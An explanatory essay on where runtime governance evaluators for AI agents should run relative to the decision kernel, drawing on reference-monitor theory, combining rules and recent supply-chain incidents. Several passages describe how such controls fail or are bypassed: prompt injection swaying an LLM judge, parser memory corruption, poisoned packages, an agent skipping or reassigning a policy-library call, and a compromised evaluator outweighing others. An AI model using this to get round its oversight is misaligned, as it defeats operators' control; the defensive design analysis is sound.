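# Should governance evaluators for AI agents share a runtime with the decision kernel or be isolated from it?

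## Evaluators, the decision kernel and the boundaries between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. These actions are tool calls, such as reading a file, sending a message, running code or moving money. A model can choose badly, and an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads, so organisations that deploy agents often add software that checks each proposed action before it runs and allows or refuses it, however the model was trained. Engineers usually call this layer runtime governance.

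An *evaluator* examines a proposed action and returns a verdict on it (allow, review or deny) or some evidence about it. The *decision kernel* is the small component that combines the verdicts under a fixed rule and alone issues the final allow or deny. Designers can load the evaluators into the kernel's own runtime, where everything shares one memory, or put them behind a boundary that an operating system or a processor enforces. Most direct writing on that choice dates from 2026 and consists of preprints and vendor documents in which teams describe and test their own systems, so much of the argument relies on older work on operating-system security.

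### The path of one payment

Suppose an accounts agent has read an invoice from a supplier its company has never paid before, and proposes to transfer 40,000 euros. The agent runtime, which is the process or machine that runs the model loop and the tool code, emits a tool call with an amount, an account number and the invoice attached.

Governance software intercepts the call before it reaches the bank. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes an intercept-evaluate-commit cycle in which the monitor suspends the call, projects the state the call would produce, and tests that state against a policy. Here the projected state is a ledger with 40,000 euros less and a new payee. If the policy blocks the call, the monitor discards the projected state and returns structured feedback that the agent can use to try something else.

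Rules can seldom use a raw tool call directly. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, therefore puts a normalisation step first, which turns every event into a request with a principal, an action, a resource and a context. For the payment, these would be the accounts agent, the transfer, the company's bank account, and surrounding facts such as the invoice and the time.

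Five evaluators then check the request. A spending rule, which takes a few lines of code, compares the amount with the company's limit for new suppliers. A sanctions lookup searches a published list, which someone has to keep up to date, for the supplier's name and account. An invoice parser in native code, such as C, reads the supplier's PDF and checks that its figures match the tool call. A machine-learned fraud classifier scores the payment based on its features. A language-model judge reads the invoice and the agent's stated reason for paying, then returns an opinion. The five differ enormously in size, in how thoroughly anyone can analyse them, and in how much input they take from outsiders.

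An ordinary permission check cannot replace governance evaluators. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) give the example of an agent that is permitted to issue refunds up to a certain amount. The permission system cannot determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent. Their framework, AgentBound, submits each action to three separate authorities and applies the most restrictive verdict.

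Raghav and colleagues distinguish evaluators, which they call *evaluation providers*, from *governance plugins*. Providers supply evidence before the decision, and plugins carry out obligations after it. In their example, a threat detector produces a prompt-injection score, the policy compares the score with a threshold, and a privacy plugin may then redact personal data from the request. The detector can be a plain matcher against a file of known bad patterns, such as `rm -rf /`, or a language model that returns a confidence score. All five payment checks are evaluation providers, whereas a component that blanked out the supplier's bank details after approval would be a governance plugin. A faulty provider can change the decision, while a faulty plugin can spoil an action that the kernel has already allowed. The distinction doesn't determine where a component runs, and Raghav and colleagues'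 plugin interface allows both local processing and calls to external services.

Once the kernel has combined the verdicts, an enforcement point, the code that can reach the bank, acts on the result. It need not be part of the kernel. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, for example, the host application applies the verdict. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, which is observing and evaluating an action, from enforcement, which is blocking, changing or reversing it. A system with mediation alone would record a fraudulent payment but could not block or reverse it.

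### Three boundaries under one word

Descriptions of these systems use "isolated" and "out of process" for three separations that have rather little to do with one another.

The boundary between agent and governance keeps the model, and any code it writes, away from the checks. The case for it is strong. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that if the rules sit in the prompt, the model receives them mixed with the text they are meant to govern. Hostile text can then override even a carefully worded rule. NVIDIA says that OpenShell, its runtime for agents, enforces policy outside the agent process, where model output cannot influence it and even a compromised agent cannot override it. *AgentKernel* (2026) puts a mandatory enforcement boundary around the agent core. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an unprivileged source of proposals and has a deterministic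 kernel check them, so that a payment tool cannot exceed a preset limit whatever the model proposes. The team reports that in its own tests, the native guardrails of two agent frameworks stopped fewer than 9% of unsafe operations, while its system, Arbiter-K, stopped 76% to 95%. Arbiter-K also tracks where data came from, so the gain does not measure the effect of the boundary alone.

The disputed boundary, between evaluator and decision kernel, lies entirely on the governance side. It determines, for instance, whether a fault in the invoice parser can reach the memory where the kernel holds the other four verdicts.

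The boundary between governance and the machine's operator concerns whoever administers the host, whether company staff, a cloud provider, or an intruder with their privileges. An administrator can normally read a process's memory or replace its program file, so process isolation that stops the parser does not stop the administrator. Anderson (1972) raised this concern in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, noting that manufacturers maintained the operating systems the Air Force used and that nobody could guarantee those systems had no "trap door".

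The case for keeping controls out of the agent's process does not settle whether evaluators should share the kernel's process. In the payment example, the boundary that NVIDIA recommends puts the agent on one side and the kernel and the five evaluators on the other. The parser may share the kernel's memory or run on a different machine, and either way the controls are outside the agent's process.

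Existing designs can separate the agent from its governance system without separating the evaluators from the decision kernel. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor that runs in a separate process from the model and acts as the only proxy between the model and its tools. Inside the monitor, four policy layers form a single ordered pipeline. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the proxy and policy engine that together enforce the network rules share one trusted supervisor. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists four trust boundaries, each with the agent on one side.

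The argument for separating the agent from the decision kernel applies partly to evaluators. Its premise is that a component that takes in hostile material should not be able to alter the component that decides. This fits the invoice parser well, because the supplier wrote the PDF, and a crafted file that triggers a memory error in native code could run an attacker's instructions inside whatever process the parser occupies. It hardly fits the spending rule, which takes in a number. The language-model judge does take in hostile material, but wording in the invoice might turn its verdict from deny to allow without corrupting any memory, and moving the judge to another process would not prevent this. *Ring-0 by Default* argues more generally that placement outside the model is necessary but not sufficient, because a model acting as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

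The kernel can treat everything from the agent as a proposal, but it cannot treat the evaluators' verdicts that way because it bases its decisions on them.

### What a reference monitor demands of an evaluator

Computer security has had a standard for mechanisms of this kind since Anderson's report. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and the threat was a user who could write programs for it. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised ones. He required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson went further and equated being small enough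 with being capable of proof.

Tamper-proofness requires that the agent be unable to change the evaluator's code, its data (the sanctions list, the classifier's weights) or its verdict on the way to the kernel. It also requires that the evaluator be unable to change the kernel's combining rule or the kernel's record of what the other evaluators returned.

Constant invocation requires a fresh verdict for each payment, because the sanctions list may have changed since the last lookup. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a format for decisions on high-risk agent actions, gives the same reason for repeating authorisation at every access. Constant invocation also requires every payment to pass through the kernel. If the fraud classifier's process holds the bank credentials, it can be used to bypass the kernel, however good its scores are. A decision format cannot prevent this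 by itself, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* assumes that the deployment provides complete mediation, protects the verifier and excludes other paths.

Smallness is the difficult requirement. A programmer can read the spending rule in a minute and prove it correct, but nobody can do that for a language model or a fraud classifier, nor, realistically, for a large PDF parser in C. Whether an evaluator must meet this requirement depends on where it runs. Anderson wrote that if a system suspends checking for some group of programs, those programs "must be considered part of the security apparatus", and then they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. An evaluator that runs unconfined in the kernel's memory is such a program.

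Anderson's example was the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system as a whole was a poor candidate for the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

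### The trusted computing base

What Anderson called the security apparatus was later named the *trusted computing base* (TCB), meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Which components belong to the TCB therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that the kernel never allows a payment on which a required evaluator has returned deny, the invoice parser belongs to the TCB only if it can overwrite the kernel's memory. If the claim is that no money goes to a supplier on the sanctions list, the sanctions lookup belongs to the TCB wherever it runs, because a wrong answer can let a prohibited payment through even from a separate machine. Isolation can shrink the TCB for claims about the kernel, but not for claims about the world that depend on the evaluator being right. Kaul and colleagues name the whole AgentBound governance service as their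 TCB, which is coherent, but it treats a flaw in any part of the service the same as a flaw in the part that decides.

Designers have two ways of keeping an evaluator from reaching the decision kernel. In *containment*, software inside a shared runtime limits what a plugin can do. A type system can do this, as can WebAssembly, a bytecode format whose programs can reach only the memory the host gives them. In *isolation*, the limits on a component are enforced from outside its runtime by an operating system, a hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), a separation kernel or the processor. The enforcer belongs to the TCB in both cases. Containment adds a compiler or a WebAssembly engine to the TCB, while isolation may add little if the decision kernel already depended on the same operating system and chip.

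Anderson hoped for this kind of saving inside the operating system. Some computers of the time used descriptors, which define what a program may refer to. He expected that restricting most of the operating system to the current user's descriptors would leave only a small part to certify.

### Four placements

Placement means where an evaluator runs relative to the decision kernel. Anderson's panel considered a similar choice but did not settle it. The panel wanted to explore both a single secure operating system for all users and a control program that gives each user a virtual machine, and to evaluate spreading the functions over physically separate machines. An evaluator of agent actions has four main possible placements.

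In a shared runtime, the evaluators run as functions or plugins inside the decision kernel's process. The kernel is a small core that its developers verify, and any limits on the evaluators come from containment.

When evaluators run in separate processes, each evaluator or group of evaluators has its own memory, and the operating system keeps the processes apart. The decision kernel sends out the request and receives the verdicts as messages.

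An enclave is a memory region that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine that the processor protects from its host in the same way. An evaluator running in either can send its verdicts with an attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which code was loaded.

A separation kernel is a minimal kernel that divides one machine into partitions that can communicate only through declared channels. Unlike the decision kernel, it makes no policy decisions. The decision kernel would run in one partition and the evaluators in others, and the system's designer would decide in advance which partitions can exchange messages.

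The five payment evaluators don't all need the same placement, and a single evaluator can be split across two. If the judge's model runs on a provider's servers, only a small adapter runs next to the kernel, where it sends the request and interprets the reply. That adapter still handles text from outside, and its placement has to be decided too.

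## What a compromised or faulty evaluator can do

An attacker can make an evaluator return a wrong verdict while its code still runs as written. An attacker who can run their own instructions inside the evaluator (*code execution*) gains access to everything its process can reach, including memory, files, credentials and network connections. Whether the evaluator shares a runtime with the decision kernel has very little effect on wrong verdicts, but it determines most of what an attacker gains from code execution.

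### Five causes of failure

Misleading input, such as a sentence in the invoice that sways the language-model judge, usually corrupts only the verdict. The damage is greater if the judge can call tools. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a system in which nine language-model agents control access to a simulated military network. Their sample prompt for the identity agent permits it to quarantine a user or device. Text that misled this agent might trigger a quarantine as well as a false verdict, though Roy and colleagues did not test for prompt injection.

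A memory error in a parser can let the attacker run code. Suppose the invoice parser, written in C, sets aside 256 bytes for the supplier's name and the PDF supplies 4,000. Without a length check, the parser writes the excess over whatever lies next in memory. Often the process just crashes, but a carefully built file can overwrite an address that the program is about to jump to, so that the processor runs the attacker's instructions. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent most such errors. A parser written in one of them can still misread an invoice, but the harm is then limited to a wrong verdict.

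An attacker who poisons a dependency can run code in the evaluator without exploiting a bug, because the evaluator loads the dependency's code as part of its own. Whether a tampered model file can also run code depends on its format. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, can carry instructions that run when a program loads the file. Some newer formats store only numbers. An attacker who tampers with those files can still change the evaluator's verdicts, for example by making a fraud classifier always score one particular supplier as safe.

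An evaluator can give wrong verdicts without being attacked. An administrator may type the limit for new suppliers as 400,000 euros instead of 4,000, or a correct rule may be applied to outdated facts. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) sent 2,400 unsafe requests to a simulated cloud system. A baseline that only checked policy let 336 through because its information was stale or incomplete. Model-based evaluators also make mistakes on their own. Agentic-ZTA granted 3 of 80 requests that it should have refused and refused 5 of 80 that it should have granted, while a rule-based program with the same policies made no errors on the same requests. An outsider who notices such a mistake can exploit it without touching any software.

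An evaluator that crashes or hangs returns no verdict, and what happens to the payment then depends on how the kernel handles a missing verdict. In a shared process, a crash in an evaluator's native code also crashes the kernel and the other evaluators.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used AI gateway, a program that passes applications' requests to language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token that leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process.

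According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that LiteLLM does not own. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that run containers.

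LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while the security vendor Snyk says about three hours in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. The longer figure is probably right, since LiteLLM's own warning covers installs during a window of more than five hours.

The second malicious version, 1.82.8, bears most directly on placement. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* explains that this version's payload ran every time Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. Suppose the adapter for the language-model judge uses LiteLLM, and the company runs the decision kernel and its five evaluators as six separate Python processes from one shared installation. The payload would run in all six, including the kernel, despite the memory boundaries between them. To protect against this kind of attack, isolated processes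 therefore need separate installations, and the kernel's should contain as few packages as possible.

Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the malware also crashed a machine at FutureSearch by accidentally starting processes without limit, which is how researchers discovered it. A process boundary alone would not have prevented the crash, because processes on one machine share its processor and memory unless an administrator sets limits. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image pins its dependencies to fixed versions.

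Seven weeks later, attackers did much the same to guardrails-ai, a package that developers use to check a model's inputs and outputs. The malicious version dates from 11 May 2026, and researchers identified it within about two hours, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the malicious version stole credentials and tried to spread to every package it could access. Its payload could do anything on the host that the process installing or importing it was allowed to do, according to Safety's *PyPI*, an entry in a vendor's database. An evaluator that imported the malicious version into the kernel's process would have given the attacker the kernel's privileges.

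Both payloads targeted credentials, and none of these accounts describes a forged verdict. The incidents show that attackers can run code inside components of this kind, and it is a small step to infer that they could then forge a payment decision.

### Why a false allow cannot cancel a deny

How much a false verdict can do depends on the kernel's combining rule. Put the verdicts in order, with allow = 0, review = 1 and deny = 2. If evaluators 1 to n return v₁, …, vₙ, the kernel's decision is the strictest of them:

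V = max(v₁, …, vₙ)

One deny is enough to refuse the payment, a rule engineers call *deny-overrides*. If no evaluator returns deny but at least one returns review, the payment goes to a person. AgentBound also applies the most restrictive verdict.

Suppose an attacker controls evaluator i and can make it return anything, but controls nothing else. Let m be the strictest verdict among the others. Then

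V = max(m, vᵢ) ≥ m

If any other evaluator returns deny, m = 2, and V = 2 for every possible vᵢ. The attacker cannot cancel the deny.

Let h be the verdict evaluator i would have returned if it were not compromised, so that the decision would have been max(m, h). If the attacker returns allow, the decision becomes m, which is less strict only if h > m, meaning evaluator i would have been stricter than all the others. Returning deny makes V = 2 and blocks the payment. The attacker can therefore only withhold evaluator i's objection or block actions.

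The proof extends to an attacker who controls several evaluators, because V is always at least as strict as the strictest honest verdict. If the sanctions lookup denies the 40,000-euro payment, an attacker who controls the parser, the classifier and the judge still can't get it through. But controlling the judge is enough if no other evaluator would block the payment.

All this assumes that the evaluators check the same request, that the attacker's evaluator does not influence the other verdicts, and that the kernel computes the maximum of what they returned. Shared memory puts each assumption at risk, sometimes without any attacker. Suppose the invoice parser works in thousands of euros and, through a bug, writes 40 instead of 40,000 into the request object that all five evaluators share. The spending rule then reads 40 euros and allows the payment. The kernel can prevent this accident by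 giving each evaluator its own copy of the request.

Copies don't stop hostile code in the same memory from overwriting a stored deny after the sanctions lookup has returned it, or from replacing the code that computes the maximum. In Python, replacing that code doesn't require a memory-safety bug, because any code in the process can assign a new function to the name the kernel uses to call its combining rule.

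A boundary protects the stored verdicts and the combining code, but evaluators can still influence one another through ordinary messages. In Agentic-ZTA, the orchestrating agent's sample prompt instructs it to help the other agents share information about a request. A false report from one agent could then change another's score, even if each ran on its own machine.

### The monotonic-restriction theorem

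*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proves a similar result for whole policies. A policy P = (R, D, C) consists of the resources it allows (R), the resources it denies (D), and constraints on how an agent may use them (C). The system combines two policies by taking what the paper calls their intersection, P₁ ∩ P₂, which keeps only the resources that both allow, collects everything that either denies, and takes the tighter of each pair of constraints.

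Let π(P) be the set of operations that P permits. The *monotonic-restriction* theorem states that, for i < j,

π(P₀ ∩ … ∩ Pⱼ) ⊆ π(P₀ ∩ … ∩ Pᵢ)

Adding policies never permits an operation that the earlier policies ruled out. The proof is by induction. Each added policy can shrink the allowed set, enlarge the denied set or tighten a constraint, none of which permits a new operation. By a second theorem, on transitive denial, if one policy denies a resource, the combined policy denies it too. This follows from the way denied sets combine.

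For example, a company policy might allow transfers up to 50,000 euros while the finance department's policy caps them at 10,000. The combined limit is 10,000, so a 40,000-euro payment fails, and no third policy can allow it. For a single request that can only be allowed or denied, this rule is the same as taking the maximum.

The theorem covers policies that someone adds. An absent policy contributes no constraints, so an attacker who can make the finance department's policy disappear raises the limit to 50,000 euros. This is equivalent to an evaluator withholding its objection.

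In the authenticated-workflows system, *policy enforcement points* apply the combined policy. Administrators can add *custom verifiers*, such as personal-data detectors and language-model judges, which correspond closely to evaluators. According to Rajagopalan and Rao, these verifiers "can only add restrictions, never remove them", and the policy checks still hold if a verifier fails or an attacker compromises it. Both claims are true of a verifier that controls only its own answer.

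Rajagopalan and Rao's proof of the system's overall security depends on *enforcement integrity*, the assumption that the verification code executes correctly and that adversaries cannot corrupt an enforcement point's memory. Their threat model excludes memory corruption and debuggers, and they compare compromising an enforcement point to compromising an operating-system kernel. By default, however, an enforcement point is a library inside the application's own process. If a custom verifier with a PDF parser written in C runs in that process, a crafted invoice could corrupt the memory that the proof assumes is safe. The program might then no longer compute the intersection of the policies, even though the theorem about those policies would still be true.

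The dispute over placement is about this assumption, and both sides can accept the whole theorem. Someone who wants evaluators in the kernel's runtime has to show that containment keeps them out of the kernel's memory. Someone who wants them elsewhere relies on an operating system or a processor for the same guarantee, and has to show that its boundary holds.

As a fallback, Rajagopalan and Rao have the receiving system verify each request independently, even if an attacker has bypassed the local enforcement point. This works if the receiver also runs an enforcement point and applies the relevant policies. But an ordinary bank doesn't know that the company's sanctions lookup returned deny, so it would accept a transfer with valid credentials. Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases with no false alarms, but none of their eleven attack patterns corrupts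 an enforcement point's memory.

### Quorums and weighted averages

Deny-overrides lets one faulty evaluator block every payment. Some designers therefore let evaluators outvote one another, but a false verdict can then do more harm.

The quorum rule in He and Yu has an approval threshold k and a rejection threshold r, and it can give some evaluators a veto. The system rejects a request if an evaluator with a veto rejects it or if at least r evaluators do. Otherwise, it approves the request if at least k evaluators approve and escalates it if fewer do. The prototype has seven evaluators in five classes, and a high-risk request needs approval from four evaluators across at least three classes.

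He and Yu do not give the prototype's rejection threshold, so this example assumes r = 4 and no evaluator with a veto. Four evaluators reject a request and three, each from a different class, approve it, so the system rejects the request. If an attacker takes over one of the four and changes its answer to approve, three honest rejections remain, one below the threshold, and the system approves the request. In general, one false approval can defeat up to r − 1 honest rejections. Setting r = 1 restores deny-overrides.

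In exchange, no single evaluator without a veto can block a request that the other six approve. The quorum also helps against ordinary errors, because a policy check, a dependency check and a simulation tend to miss different ones. When He and Yu removed the consensus step, a single evaluator would have let through 61 of 200 requests with malformed evaluator output, while the full system stopped all 200. But malformed output is easier to catch than well-formed, false output, and He and Yu include the evaluators in their trusted computing base, which they assume no attacker has compromised. For protected resources, they add vetoes, which act as deny-overrides for the evaluators that hold them.

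Agentic-ZTA combines deny-overrides with a weighted average. Three core agents, which check identity, certificates and threats, can each refuse a request outright. If none of those consulted does, the system also consults supporting agents. Each agent i supplies a trust score sᵢ and a confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1, and the system computes

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

It allows the request if T reaches a threshold, for example 0.70 in a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 in a high-sensitivity one.

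Take the four agents and the confidences from one of Roy and colleagues' own worked cases: identity 0.95, threat detection 0.70, device monitoring 0.70 and data-access policy 0.95. Suppose the identity and threat agents give a trust score of 1.0, while the device and data-access agents both object with a score of 0.2. Then

T = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.14 + 0.19) / 3.30 = 0.60

and a low-sensitivity zone refuses the request. If an attacker changes the data-access agent's score to 1.0,

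T = (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.14 + 0.95) / 3.30 = 0.83

and the zone allows it, although the device agent still objects. Roy and colleagues claim that a compromised agent can block access but can never allow it alone. That holds if an honest core agent denies the request. Their own formula contradicts it for a request to which only supporting agents object.

The agents also report their own confidence, which gives an attacker a second number to falsify. If three honest agents each report a confidence of 0.3 and the compromised one reports 1, the compromised agent carries 53% of the weight. Isolation would keep the compromised agent from altering the other scores in memory, but it can outweigh them without altering them.

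### How likely two denials are to fail together

The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities do not come from measurements. Suppose that each of the five payment evaluators has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that gives an attacker code execution, and that the five compromises are independent. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

In a shared runtime without containment, any one of these compromises gives the attacker access to the kernel's memory, so the 4.9% yearly chance of at least one compromise is also the chance that the attacker controls every decision.

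If the evaluators are isolated and still combined under deny-overrides, an attacker has to control both evaluators to push through a payment that two of them would refuse. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, which is about 490 times smaller than with a shared runtime. If only one evaluator would refuse the payment, the chance is 1%, so isolation reduces it only about fivefold.

The 0.01% figure holds only if the boundary is perfect. Let q be the chance that an attacker who has code execution in some evaluator also breaks through to the kernel. The total risk for the payment with two objectors is then roughly 0.01% + 4.9% × q. If q is 10%, the total is 0.5%. Once q exceeds about 0.2%, a breach of the boundary adds more risk than the loss of both evaluators. The same formula applies to a shared runtime with containment, where q is the chance of escaping the containment, so the comparison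 between placements depends heavily on how q differs between them.

The other weak point is the assumption that evaluators fail independently. Several evaluators might share a package such as LiteLLM. If a tenth of each evaluator's risk comes from one common dependency, the chance of losing both objectors in a year rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, even with a perfect boundary.

A misleading document can defeat several evaluators without compromising any of them. Suppose a sanctioned supplier sends an invoice under another company's name, with consistent figures and a plausible description of the work. The parser finds that the figures match the tool call, and the judge finds nothing wrong with the text. The sanctions lookup finds no match because it searches for the name the agent copied from the invoice. If the invoice had shown the true name, the lookup and the judge might both have returned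 deny.

Suppose two evaluators each miss 5% of fraudulent invoices. If their errors are independent, 0.25% get past both. If both miss the same invoices, 5% do. Moving the evaluators to separate processes, enclaves or partitions changes neither figure. He and Yu warn that evaluators with a common data source or a common model failure protect less than their number suggests. All the agents in Agentic-ZTA run on one Llama 3.1 model with different prompts and policy collections, so text that misleads one may well mislead others. Evidence that the supplier does not control, such as bank details from an official register, would do more against this attack than changing where the evaluators run.

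### What each placement exposes

The entries in the table are for an attacker who has code execution in one evaluator but has not broken through any boundary around it. "Keys" covers bank credentials, signing keys and access tokens. The entries are based on how each mechanism works, and careless configuration can make any of them worse.

| Placement | Other verdicts | Kernel memory | Keys | Request data | Availability |
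|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runtime, no containment | Attacker can read and change them | Attacker can read and change it | Every key in the process | Every request in the process | Attacker can stop the kernel and all evaluators |
| Shared runtime with containment | Out of reach | Out of reach | Only keys that the host passes to the evaluator | Only fields that the host passes to it | An endless loop can stall the kernel unless the host sets limits |
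| Separate process | Out of reach | Out of reach | The evaluator's own keys, plus any in files or environment variables it can read | Only requests that the kernel sends it | The evaluator's own verdict; the whole machine if the operating system sets no limits |
| Enclave or confidential virtual machine | Out of reach if the kernel runs in a separate process or virtual machine | Same condition; some enclaves can access the memory of the process that hosts them | Only keys that their owner releases to the evaluator | Only requests that the kernel sends it | The evaluator's own verdict; other programs too if they share resources without limits |
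| Separation kernel | Out of reach unless a declared channel carries them | Out of reach | Only keys in the evaluator's partition | Only data that arrives through declared channels | The evaluator's own verdict, if each partition has a fixed share of time and memory |

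## The case for one runtime with a small verified core

Engineers can run evaluators in the decision kernel's runtime without having to trust the evaluators. In the strongest version of this design, containment separates the evaluators from a small verified core, which checks the evidence they return and is the only component that can release an action. Every action goes through one code path that no caller can skip. The evaluators can use all the information the core holds about the request, engineers don't have to design a message format, and the core is small enough to verify.

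### A single code path

fak's *The Policy Runs Inside the Kernel* argues for one address space on practical grounds. fak, a Go program for running AI agents, treats the model as an untrusted program and each tool call as a system call, which is how an ordinary program asks the operating system to do something on its behalf. Each call passes through one function, where a ranked chain of checks runs before the tool does. A check can allow, deny or defer, and the strictest answer wins.

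The main argument is that fast checks let a system refuse by default. On the developers' machine, a check inside the process took about 2.4 microseconds, and a check that started a new process took 6.9 milliseconds. In a session of 1,000 tool calls with four checks each, checking would take 10 milliseconds inside the process and 28 seconds with a new process for each check. fak's developers think that such delays are why operators let calls through when a check is slow or fails. They admit that nobody runs the slower arrangement. An evaluator process that stays running and answers over a socket avoids the start-up delay, so the figures are evidence against starting a process for every check, but not much evidence against keeping the evaluator in a separate process.

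The developers also argue that a model cannot talk its way past a check on the call path. This is true of a fixed list of permitted tools but not of a language-model judge, whichever process the check runs in. The argument therefore supports using fixed rules rather than models, but it doesn't settle whether evaluators should share the kernel's runtime.

fak's guarantee covers only the names of tools. If the company permits its agent to use the transfer tool, the list permits a transfer of any size to any account. fak can also match patterns in a call's arguments, but its developers warn that an attacker can reword a command to avoid a pattern. They plan proper limits on amounts and hosts but have not released them.

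A single code path is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's open-source blog, presents the toolkit's policy engine as a Python library that developers import to intercept tool calls before they run. If the agent's own program imports the library, the two share a process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes three ways to bypass such a library without exploiting a bug: the agent's code can leave out the call, assign a new function to the library's name, or change the returned verdict to "allowed" before the next step reads it.

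Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than operating-system or hardware isolation, and recommends adding containers and network policies underneath. The toolkit's "execution rings" are named after processor privilege levels, but they are software rules that depend on an agent's trust score. mosiddi also describes a *sidecar*, a second container that runs the policy engine next to the agent's container. The engine's pattern rules and intent classifier can then share a runtime while the agent stays outside it, as the case for one runtime requires.

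The toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. Microsoft gives the example of a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets the policy files, so the dashboard shows the agent as governed although no rule applies. A strict mode denies any action that no rule permits, and an error during evaluation also leads to a denial. fak, by contrast, permits nothing when its policy is empty.

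Neither default depends on where the evaluators run. If a kernel starts from "allow" and applies the strictest verdict it finds, it will allow the action when it finds no verdicts. The core therefore needs its own list of evaluators that must answer before it can allow an action.

### Shared context and message formats

Inside one runtime, the kernel and an evaluator can use the same typed number for a payment amount. If the kernel instead sends the text "40.000" to an evaluator in another process, meaning forty thousand in German notation, a program with English settings reads it as forty. Sharing a runtime also lets the kernel pass the object the evaluators examined to the code that calls the bank, so that the payment they examined is the one that runs. And the fraud classifier can look up the agent's earlier payments, so nobody has to decide in advance which ones to send it.

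Containment removes some of this advantage. A plugin that cannot reach the kernel's memory cannot follow references to the kernel's objects, so the kernel has to copy the request into the plugin's memory in an agreed layout, which is a message format. A compiler can prevent many mistakes by generating the code that writes and reads this format from one definition, but it can do the same for separate processes. Access to all the kernel's data would also be useful to an attacker who took over the invoice parser. With contained evaluators, the case for one runtime therefore rests mostly on the single code path and the small core.

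### Untrusted tactics beside a trusted kernel

Theorem provers have run untrusted code and a trusted core in one process since the 1970s, when Robin Milner and colleagues at Edinburgh built LCF, a program for constructing formal proofs. In LCF, a theorem is a value of a special type. Only the trusted core's functions can create one, and each function applies one rule of logic. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes a theorem "A implies B" and a theorem "A", checks that the two As are identical, and returns the theorem "B".

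Users write *tactics*, which are programs that search for proofs. A tactic runs in the same memory as the kernel, but the language's type system lets it create theorems only by calling the kernel's functions. A faulty tactic may fail, run forever or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel and the type system are correct. HOL Light, a later prover of the same kind, has ten basic rules and a kernel of a few hundred lines.

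Rocq, the prover formerly called Coq, separates searching from checking more completely. Its tactics build a proof object, and the kernel checks the finished object regardless of how the tactics found it. The proof object is a *certificate*, evidence that is easier to check than to find.

In agent governance, a permit to act could serve the same role as the theorem. The code that calls the bank would accept only a value of type permit. Only the decision kernel could create a permit, and it would do so only after checking the evaluators' certificates.

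The analogy to proof assistants is imperfect because people who write tactics usually want a correct proof, while an attacker inside the invoice parser would look for a way around the type system. The kernel can also check a certificate just as well when it comes from another process. Certificate checking therefore makes it less important where an evaluator runs, and it supports a shared runtime mainly by removing one reason for isolation.

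### Certificates for the five payment checks

Under deny-overrides, a false deny can only block a payment, so the core mainly needs evidence for allow verdicts. For some evaluators, allow is harder to support than deny.

The spending rule can supply a complete certificate. It returns the number of the rule it matched, the limit and the amount, and the core compares the amount with the limit again. A rule this small could just as well be part of the core.

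The sanctions lookup can easily prove a match by returning the entry. To justify an allow, it has to prove that no entry exists. The publisher could make this possible by sorting the list and signing a hash tree over it, which lets anyone confirm a single entry without the whole list. The lookup would return the two neighbouring entries between which the supplier's name would fall. The core would check the signature and its date, then confirm that the entries are neighbours and that the name falls between them. This works only for exact names, but sanctions screening also has to catch aliases and misspellings, which may be anywhere in the list.

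The invoice parser can provide a certificate if the supplier sends a digitally signed electronic invoice with a labelled field for the amount. The core then checks the signature and compares the field with the tool call. A PDF is much harder because the core would need its own PDF parser to decompress the file and work out what the page shows.

The fraud classifier can sometimes prove that it calculated its score correctly. If the classifier is a small decision tree, it can list the comparisons that led to the score, and the core can repeat them. For a large neural network, the core would normally have to run the network again. Either way, the certificate shows that the model gives this payment a low score, but the payment may still be fraudulent.

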